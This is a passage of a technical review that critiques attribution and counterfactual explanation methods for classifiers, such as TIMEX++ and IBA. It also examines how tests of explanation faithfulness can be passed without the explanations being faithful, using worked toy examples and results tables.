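That multiplication rules out the thousand invisible changes in the top row of the linear example, but it can't ensure that the remaining changes mean anything. All the features in that example have the same weight, so any ten of them would work equally well. A visible change to a small region can also be an attack. Freiesleben mentions a sticker that makes image classifiers classify images as toasters. Zheng and colleagues' penalty on jumps in the mask even favours continuous stretches, which are the time-series equivalent of such a sticker.

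Confining changes to the mask can also create an artefact. If the generator raises every value inside the mask while the neighbouring values stay the same, the trace jumps at the mask's edge. L_KL may discourage this, but it compares whole collections of series, so a few abrupt edges might barely change it.

### Which prediction does the mask explain?

The argument for combining attribution and counterfactuals in one method is that each can be used to check the other. The counterfactual changes only the features that the attribution identified. If the label flips, Zheng and colleagues count this as causal verification of the attribution.

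Their training procedure doesn't carry out that check. In counterfactual mode, the loss for reaching the target label updates both the mask network and the generator. The mask network therefore learns which features could be changed to produce Y''. These can differ from the features that produced Y, which the label loss doesn't measure.

Suppose a model outputs "abnormal" if any of five voltages exceeds 8. In the trace 9, 2, 9, 2, 2, either 9 is enough for "abnormal", so the most compact attribution keeps only one of them. Lowering that 9 leaves the trace abnormal because of the other 9, so no counterfactual can be confined to the attribution, even though the attribution is correct.

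For the trace 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, by contrast, the attribution needs all five features, because every voltage has to stay low to guarantee "normal". The counterfactual needs only one, because raising any of the voltages above 8 changes the label.

Training the mask for the target label is therefore a sensible way to find counterfactuals, but finding one no longer verifies the attribution. Checking the attribution would require freezing the mask for the original prediction, training only the generator, and comparing the result with those from random masks of the same size. Zheng and colleagues don't report this comparison or how much their two kinds of mask overlap.

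### Fewer changes, but larger ones

Zheng and colleagues compared their counterfactuals with four existing methods on four synthetic and two real datasets. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that received the target label, and confidence is the average probability the classifier gave that label. They also report a score called sparsity, which they describe as the share of features left alone, although their formula gives the share changed. The table uses the formula's meaning. For both distances, lower is closer to the original:

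| Dataset | Method | Validity | Confidence | Share changed | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.828 |
| FreqShapes | CONFETTI | 0.990 | 0.512 | 0.349 | 0.242 | 0.538 |
| FreqShapes | TIMEX++ | 0.974 | 0.964 | 0.214 | 0.339 | 0.757 |
| ECG | CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| ECG | CONFETTI | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
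| ECG | TIMEX++ | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.084 | 0.251 | 0.767 |
| Epilepsy | CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.996 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| Epilepsy | CONFETTI | 0.798 | 0.423 | 0.334 | 0.212 | 0.417 |
| Epilepsy | TIMEX++ | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.139 | 0.255 | 0.698 |

CoMTE replaces parts of a series with parts of a training example that has the target label. On these single-channel datasets it replaced nearly the whole series, so its validity was perfect because its counterfactuals were almost copies of training examples. CONFETTI made smaller changes overall, but its counterfactuals barely crossed the decision boundary, with confidence of about one half. M-CELS changed only 2% of the values on ECG and reached the target label 23% of the time.

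TIMEX++ arguably offers the best compromise on FreqShapes and Epilepsy. It changed about a fifth of the values in FreqShapes and about a seventh in Epilepsy, and the classifier was confident in the new label.

The ECG results are less favourable. TIMEX++ changed 8% of each trace but failed on 15% of the attempts, and its squared distance was twice CoMTE's. Each altered value moved by about 3.0 on average (the absolute distance divided by the share changed), compared with 0.28 for CoMTE, which is the average gap between a trace and a real trace from the other class. The altered values may be in the central spike, where heartbeats differ most, or they may be outside the range of real heartbeats. In either case, the linear example leads us to expect larger moves when changes are confined.

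The mask didn't always stay small. On SeqComb-UV, TIMEX++ changed 52% of the values, and its counterfactuals had a validity of 0.890 and were further from the originals than CoMTE's by both distances. By squared distance, they were further than CoMTE's on three of the six datasets, although Zheng and colleagues say that their counterfactuals have substantially lower distances than those of CoMTE and AB-CF, another method that makes extensive changes.

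In a second experiment on the synthetic data, the counterfactual could have any label other than the original. TIMEX++ had a validity of 1.000 on all four datasets. But it tried several target labels and kept the counterfactual with the highest confidence, not the closest one, and its squared distance was larger than CoMTE's on three of the four datasets. Freiesleben's concern about closeness applies here, since the extra changes may suggest that features mattered when they didn't.

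The method's speed is a clear advantage. Explaining one batch of Epilepsy data took 0.14 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for CoMTE and about 4,500 for CONFETTI. The comparison excludes training, which takes longer when there are more possible target labels.

### Surviving noise doesn't make a change meaningful

To test whether their counterfactuals were adversarial, Zheng and colleagues also added standard Gaussian noise at random time steps and checked whether the model still predicted the target label. With noise at half the time steps, validity stayed above 0.8 on both FreqShapes and LowVar. CONFETTI's validity fell sharply, while CoMTE was about as robust as TIMEX++.

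The linear model is a counterexample to the idea that, because adversarial noise is fragile, any robust change must be meaningful. Adding standard Gaussian noise to 500 of its 1,000 features changes the total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2. A counterfactual that only just crosses the boundary loses its label about half the time, but one that crosses it by 4.5 keeps its label about 98% of the time.

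An attacker can get that margin by spreading a shift of 6.5 over all 1,000 features, moving each by 0.065. This change would also be invisible, and it would pass the test. The test measures how far a counterfactual lies beyond the boundary. The results fit that reading, since the two methods that survived had high confidence and CONFETTI's was about one half.

### The missing comparisons

The central claim is that an unconfined search produces adversarial noise and that confinement prevents it. Testing this requires an unconfined baseline, but none of the four comparison methods is a plain gradient search like Wachter and colleagues'. The simplest baseline would use TIMEX++ with a mask of all ones. Without one, we can't tell how often adversarial noise occurs on these datasets or how much of it the mask removes.

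The experiment that removes parts of the loss has a gap in the same place. Zheng and colleagues write that without the background penalty, sparsity and distance deteriorate dramatically and the generator scatters changes across the whole series. Their table of results has no row for that penalty. It does have a row for removing a "reference distance" term, L_dr, which doesn't appear under that name in the printed objective:

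| Dataset | Share changed, full | Share changed, without L_dr | Squared distance, full | Squared distance, without L_dr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.757 | 1.107 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.305 | 0.129 | 0.353 | 0.771 |
| ECG | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.767 | 1.675 |

If L_dr is the background penalty under an older name, the results contradict the text, because the changes grew larger without spreading across the series, and on SeqComb-MV they covered less of it. The pattern looks more like the removal of an ordinary penalty on distance from the original, which would restrain E inside the mask. In that case, there are no results for the background penalty. Removing it would probably not spread the changes beyond the mask, since under the formula a finished counterfactual cannot change anything outside a binary mask, whether or not training included the penalty.

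There is also no evidence that the counterfactuals are realistic. The measurements of distance from the training data cover only the inputs that TIMEX++ generates for attribution. Removing L_KL lowered the validity of the counterfactuals by 0.02 to 0.04 on three datasets, but validity doesn't measure realism. The same measures would be easy to calculate for the counterfactuals, and might show whether the large changes on ECG fall outside the range of real heartbeats. They wouldn't be enough alone, because Hvilshøj and colleagues found that tiny changes can score well on such measures.

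Two further tests would need little new work. Zheng and colleagues made separate counterfactuals for the transformer, the LSTM and the convolutional network on some of the datasets. They could use the LSTM and the convolutional network as oracles by giving them the counterfactuals made for the transformer.

The synthetic datasets allow a more direct test, because a known rule generated their labels. Applying that rule to each counterfactual would show whether it belongs to the target class or the classifier has misclassified it. Misclassification is Freiesleben's criterion for an adversarial example, and few other datasets allow an exact check of it.

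## Tests of whether the explanations are faithful

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Researchers use tests to rule out particular kinds of error, but an explainer can pass many of them without being faithful, especially if its training loss resembles the test.

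### Removing or keeping the top-ranked features

The most common tests change the input and measure how the output changes. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels, highest-ranked first. Deletion starts from the original and removes them in the same order. With a good ranking, the model's confidence should rise quickly under insertion and fall quickly under deletion. A third test, Sensitivity-N, hides random sets of features and checks whether their total attribution predicts the change in output.

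A good score rules out the possibility that the top-ranked features make no difference to the model under the chosen fill. That is weak evidence if the explainer trained on the same fill. Take the earlier five-voltage model, which outputs "abnormal" when the highest voltage exceeds the average of the others by more than 5. Suppose an explainer learns to preserve the model's output with zeros in place of the hidden voltages, and may keep only one voltage. The trace 2, 9, 6, 2, 2 is abnormal because of the 9, but keeping the 6 satisfies the training loss equally well:

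| Voltage | Keep only this, zeros elsewhere | Keep only this, means elsewhere | Replace only this with zero | Replace only this with its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 9 | abnormal | abnormal | normal | normal |
| the 6 | abnormal | normal | abnormal | abnormal |

The first test repeats the training loss, so both masks pass it, and a perfect score shows only that the optimiser worked. Testing on new traces wouldn't distinguish them either, because any voltage above 5 looks abnormal among zeros. The other three tests do distinguish the masks, because each uses a different fill or removes the voltage instead of keeping it.

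A milder version of this problem appears in work on chest X-rays. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, describe IBA, which adds noise inside the network, as a "preservation game" that looks for a small region that is enough to keep the prediction. Their variant, Inverse IBA, looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, and it did better than IBA on the deletion test. Inverse IBA removes hidden activations while the test removes pixels, so this result was not guaranteed. But a method that optimises deletion has an advantage on a deletion test whether or not its maps are more faithful.

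By this standard, the removal test for TIMEX++ was better designed than most. The test replaced the top features with means or zeros, whereas TIMEX++ learned its masks by keeping features and generating the rest.

### Information in the shape of the mask

As with the bird's outline under ROAR, a model trained on the altered images can read the class from the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters. Let C be the class, M the mask and X̃ the image after filling. The chain rule for mutual information gives

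I(C;X̃) = I(C;X̃|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|X̃)

The left side is the quantity the test measures. It should measure the first term on the right, which is the information the visible pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the part of the mask's information that the fill hides.

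If the filled image reveals exactly which pixels are missing, the mitigator is zero and the mask's information counts in full. A constant fill comes close, because patches of a single colour are easy to spot. Rong and colleagues used the average colour as the fill with the attribution methods that Hooker and colleagues had tested, and found that the masks alone carried almost as much class information as the whole test measured.

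The corner signal from the majority example is the extreme case. The visible corner is always white, so its color reveals nothing, but the choice of corner reveals the full 1 bit. If the hidden pixels are marked as hidden, the mitigator is 0 and the explanation scores 1 bit. If a generator instead fills them with realistic values, the image no longer shows which corner the mask kept, so the mitigator is 1 bit and the score falls to 0.

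A fixed classifier is less exposed to this problem because it has never learned a code for masks, although a grey patch in the shape of a bird might still look like a bird to it. Rong and colleagues' ROAD test is designed to make the missing pixels hard to identify. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on three image classifiers for this reason, alongside insertion and deletion. The paper tests a variant of Integrated Gradients, so its results provide little evidence about bottleneck methods. ROAD also has the bias towards blurry maps described earlier.

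### Detecting encoding directly

Hiding the mask's shape prevents one evaluator from using a code, but it doesn't show which explanations contain one. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli et al., 2024) defines encoding, which this report calls signalling, through conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if the explainer's choice of features provides information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide.

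In the majority example, a white corner on its own leaves the output at 50–50, but knowing that the explainer chose corner A determines the output, so that explanation encodes. An explainer that reveals two agreeing features does not encode, because two 1s guarantee that the majority is 1. The definition is therefore more lenient than the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues proposed, which this explainer failed.

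Puli and colleagues prove that three existing scores, ROAR, FRESH and EVAL-X, can fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. FRESH trains a new predictor on the explanations, and EVAL-X is an evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on random masks. The failure of EVAL-X may be surprising, because random masks contain no code for it to learn.

The majority example shows how it can happen. An evaluator trained on random masks sees one feature with the value 1 and gives the majority a 75% chance of being 1. Suppose one explainer always shows the first feature, while another picks a feature at random from those on the winning side:

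| The explainer shows | Does it encode? | Evaluator's accuracy | Average log₂ probability of the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first feature | no | 75% | −0.81 |
| one feature on the winning side | yes | 100% | −0.42 |
| all three features | no | 100% | 0 |

The second explainer encodes because its choice of what to show turns a 75% chance into a certainty. The evaluator has no access to the rule behind the choice, but it predicts correctly every time because the explainer always shows it evidence for the right answer. Showing all three features still gets the best score, but the compactness term penalises that option, so an explainer trained against an evaluator like EVAL-X might learn the strategy in the second row.

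Puli and colleagues developed a score, STRIPE-X, which ranks explanations that don't encode the label above those that do. They applied it to a language model's explanations of sentiment in film reviews. The explanations encoded the label even though the researchers had prompted the model to avoid this.

Passing such a test rules out signalling but not other errors. In the toy heartbeat example, an explainer that always showed heart rate would not signal anything, but it would still be wrong about a model that uses only width.

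### Fine-tuning the model before scoring

Another remedy, *F-Fidelity* (2024), fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs instead of training a new model from scratch. It then scores explanations by removing features from the copy's inputs. As in Hase and colleagues' remedy, random masking gets the copy used to missing features without teaching it to infer the label from which features are missing.

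The researchers checked the F-Fidelity test by degrading an explainer with increasing amounts of random noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they knew the correct ranking of the degraded versions in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that ranking more consistently than existing tests did.

Checking whether the test can spot noise in an explanation is sensible but narrow. Noise makes an explanation worse in a simple way. Explanations that look good for the wrong reason, such as a signal or a map of what a cardiologist would mark, are harder cases, and spotting noise doesn't show that the test would catch them.

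The fine-tuned copy can also learn to use features that the original ignored. The original heartbeat model uses only width, so its output is no better than a guess when a mask keeps only heart rate. During fine-tuning on random masks, the copy learns that a fast rate means "abnormal" three times out of four. It then gets 75% of the outputs right from heart rate alone, so heart rate scores well on the test even though the original never used it.

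*F-Fidelity* also reports that the score can be used to infer the size of the correct explanation. That could help in choosing β, which controls the size of a bottleneck explanation and is otherwise set somewhat arbitrarily. But the result assumes that the explainer is already faithful, so it can't establish faithfulness.

### Networks with known answers

Planting a pattern in synthetic data provides a known answer to compare explanations with, but a trained network may not use the whole pattern. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with images whose label depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly ignored the centre would have scored lower for leaving out part of the pattern. The same could happen on the synthetic series used to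 test TIMEX++.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it finds the most common colour among several coloured patches. It detects each colour, counts the pixels and compares the totals, so every pixel in the patches matters equally. They compare an explainer's map with this known answer using an F1 score, and count any score below 0.5 as a failure. They note that failing on one network disproves a claim that the explainer works on all such networks, but passing doesn't prove that it works on the others.

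IBA, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the output, all passed. Zhang and colleagues judged IBA the most faithful of the three. To accommodate these methods, they smoothed the correct attributions to match their blurry maps and counted only pixels that supported the prediction, since none of the three can show evidence against it. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey.

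IBA may have found so many of the relevant pixels partly because its blur and short search kept it from fully minimising its objective. The network's raw score for a colour is the number of pixels of that colour, so a lead of just 12 pixels gives a colour odds of about 163,000 to 1 over any one rival. An ideal bottleneck could in principle keep a dozen pixels and discard the rest, and so miss most of the relevant ones.

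The hand-built network also provides a way to test the tests. Zhang and colleagues made a second version that responds unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by each removal test and by agreement with the known answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the two:

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
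|---|---|---|---|
| ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| responds unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the more realistic network, insertion was nearly useless for ranking the methods. Even without that problem, its correlation was only moderate, which counts against the many papers that rely mainly on insertion and deletion. The correlations come from a small set of methods on an artificial task, so their exact values may not hold for other models.

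### Building the evidence into the image

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) construct inputs for a trained network. They start with an image of random noise and use gradient descent to create a patch that triggers a chosen class. They add conditions to the search to control what the patch does. For example, a "null" patch triggers one class but leaves the score for another unchanged, so an explanation of the second class should ignore it.

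They ran four tests of this kind:

- **Null patch:** one patch triggers the class and another has no effect on it. The score measures how much attribution the null patch gets.
- **Two classes:** each patch triggers a different class. The score measures how much the explanations of the two classes overlap.
- **One patch:** the image has a patch for one class only. The score measures whether the explanation of an unrelated class highlights it too.
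- **Redundant patches:** either of two patches is enough for the class. The score is the correlation between their attributions.

Lower is better on the first three tests and higher is better on the last:

| Method | Null patch | Two classes | One patch | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
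| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.030 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

IBA did well on the first two tests, so it does not simply highlight whatever stands out. Grad-CAM, an older method that needs much less computation, did better on all four tests. IBA's null score rose from 0.211 at the last layer tested to 0.315 at the first, which is consistent with earlier evidence that IBA works worse near the input.

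The negative score for redundant patches confirms the weakness in the two-dog example, since IBA tends to favour one patch even though the model may have used both. Khakzar and colleagues report that, with only one patch, IBA tends to highlight it even when explaining a class the patch doesn't affect, and they suggest that all removal-based methods may do this. The behaviour resembles the forced explanations M2IB produced for mismatched captions.

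These images look nothing like photographs, and the optimiser may not make a null patch completely null. Still, the tests don't depend on human judgements of what should matter, and they don't automatically favour compact masks.

Neither study comes from the group that introduced IBA, but both are only partly independent because Zhang, Li and Khakzar also worked on InputIBA, which extends IBA. The studies concern image classifiers, so they do not test the learned masks of VIBI or TIMEX++.

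### Agreement with people

Comparing a map with an expert's annotation measures plausibility. It can rule out a map that the expert would find baffling, but the score depends on the model as well as the explainer. In the 2021 X-ray study by Khakzar and colleagues, changing the class weighting during training raised the overlap between Inverse IBA's maps and doctors' boxes from 0.024 to 0.065, while the classifier's AUROC barely changed, from 0.790 to 0.788. With no improvement in the explainer, the overlap apparently rose because the model had learned to use different regions.

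In the same study, IBA's average overlap with the boxes was 0.114, the same as that of raw gradients. A version that combined IBA maps from several layers reached 0.189.

Doctors may approve of a map even if the classifier is poor. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, asked four physicians to compare IBA with Grad-CAM on 30 lung scans from a COVID-19 dataset. The physicians preferred IBA in most cases and judged that it located the diseased regions in most of the scans. But the classifier was right on only 74% of the test images, and a map that always marks the lesion can't easily explain why the classifier was wrong on the rest.

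Explanations matched expert annotations less closely for blood cells. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods, including IBA and InputIBA, with a specialist's annotations. All four matched the annotations on two of the example cells. On the others, the methods highlighted different regions and only sometimes matched the annotations.

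An explainer can score well on these tests while depending little on the model. On ECGs, TIMEX++'s masks still covered most of the QRS interval after Liu and colleagues removed the only term in its objective that involved the classifier.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that would catch that kind of failure. It replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and produces the explanations again. If the maps stay the same, they can't depend on what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues recount in the InputIBA paper that some popular methods failed the test, even though their maps looked convincing.

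When an explainer trains a mask network, a test that randomises the classifier also needs to retrain that network. The mask network in TIMEX++ receives only the input, so its masks stay the same until it is retrained. On ECGs, retraining it for a random classifier and measuring the masks' overlap with the QRS interval would show how much of the original overlap of 0.660 came from the data alone.

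Passing this test shows that an explanation depends on the model, but it may depend only on the label the model predicts. For example, an explainer might signal each of two labels by selecting a different corner of the input. If new weights swapped the model's two outputs, the explainer would swap the corners and pass, even though the corners would still be irrelevant to the prediction.

### A definition in two parts

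All these tests involve changing something and observing the result, and they disagree about which changes are fair. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the choice into their definition. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
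- **Validity:** the model's training covered those interventions.

If Δ is the change in the model's raw score when someone carries out the intervention, and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution implies, agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

A faithfulness test should name its interventions, because an explanation can pass with some and fail with others. The earlier model outputs "abnormal" if any voltage exceeds 8. For the trace 9, 2, 9, 2, 2, replacing either 9 alone doesn't change the output, so an attribution that gives both 9s a score of zero correctly predicts the effect of replacing any one value. It fails when both 9s are replaced with values of 8 or less, because the output then changes.

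IBA only partly meets the first condition. Its scores are in bits, and a score of 2 bits for a region doesn't imply any particular change in the output. One prediction does follow from the maps, that replacing all the zero-score activations with noise won't change the label, and the search itself checks this. IBA fails the second condition because the network was never trained with noise in that layer.

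TIMEX++ implies that the label will stay the same when a generator replaces everything outside the mask. The generated series may resemble the classifier's training data more than padded series do, but the classifier wasn't trained on them. A matching label is also weaker evidence of faithfulness when the generator has learned to produce it. The counterfactuals give the most precise prediction, since each specifies an exact edit and the label that should result, and running the model once shows whether the prediction is correct. It is unknown whether the edited series resemble anything in the classifier's training data.

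The methods that come closest to giving faithful explanations train their own predictors on incomplete inputs. In the model that Paranjape and colleagues trained, the predictor receives only the selected sentences. The explanation is faithful when the selection is held fixed, because changing any other sentence then has no effect on the prediction. But if the selector runs again on the edited text, it may select different sentences and the prediction may change, so the explanation may no longer be faithful.

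Hase and colleagues' argument for removal tests counts against the validity condition, because even a strange edit causes the change that follows in a fixed model's output. Under the 2026 definition, an attribution that predicted such changes perfectly would still be unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues, who wrote the definition, also work with Guide Labs, and the definition suits that company's language model, Steerling-8B. The model learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word is a valid intervention for it and for few of its rivals.

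### A limit on attribution, and which methods it covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can't reliably answer simple questions about a model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline:

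sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear. For reasonably flexible models, including typical neural networks, nobody can guarantee that inferring a model's behavior near an input from these methods' scores alone will work better than random guessing, because two models can have the same scores and behave in opposite ways there.

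The result applies only to complete attribution methods, meaning those whose scores must add up to a difference in the model's output. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a limit on every attribution method, which is too broad. It doesn't apply to most bottleneck methods, because they aren't complete. IBA's scores add up to an estimate of the bits that got through the bottleneck, and the probabilities in a TIMEX++ mask add up to the expected number of kept features.

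NIB, the noiseless method for matching images and captions, is an exception. It applies Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer, so its scores are complete and linear in that layer's activations. The theorem's limit should therefore apply to anyone who uses the scores to infer how changing an activation would change the match.

The methods that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable for the same questions. Suppose one model outputs "abnormal" when the third voltage is above 5, and another does so only when it is between 5 and 7. For a trace with a third voltage of 6 and a fill of 2, both outputs depend only on that voltage, so the ideal mask is the same for both models. Raising the voltage to 8 leaves the first model's output at "abnormal" but changes the second's to "normal". A patient can't tell from the mask which of these would happen.

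Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. The simplest way to learn what the model predicts at a voltage of 8, for example, is to input 8. A counterfactual search also runs the model on changed inputs, but it reports only one edit that changed the prediction. Learning how the model behaves across a range of voltages would require testing other values as well.
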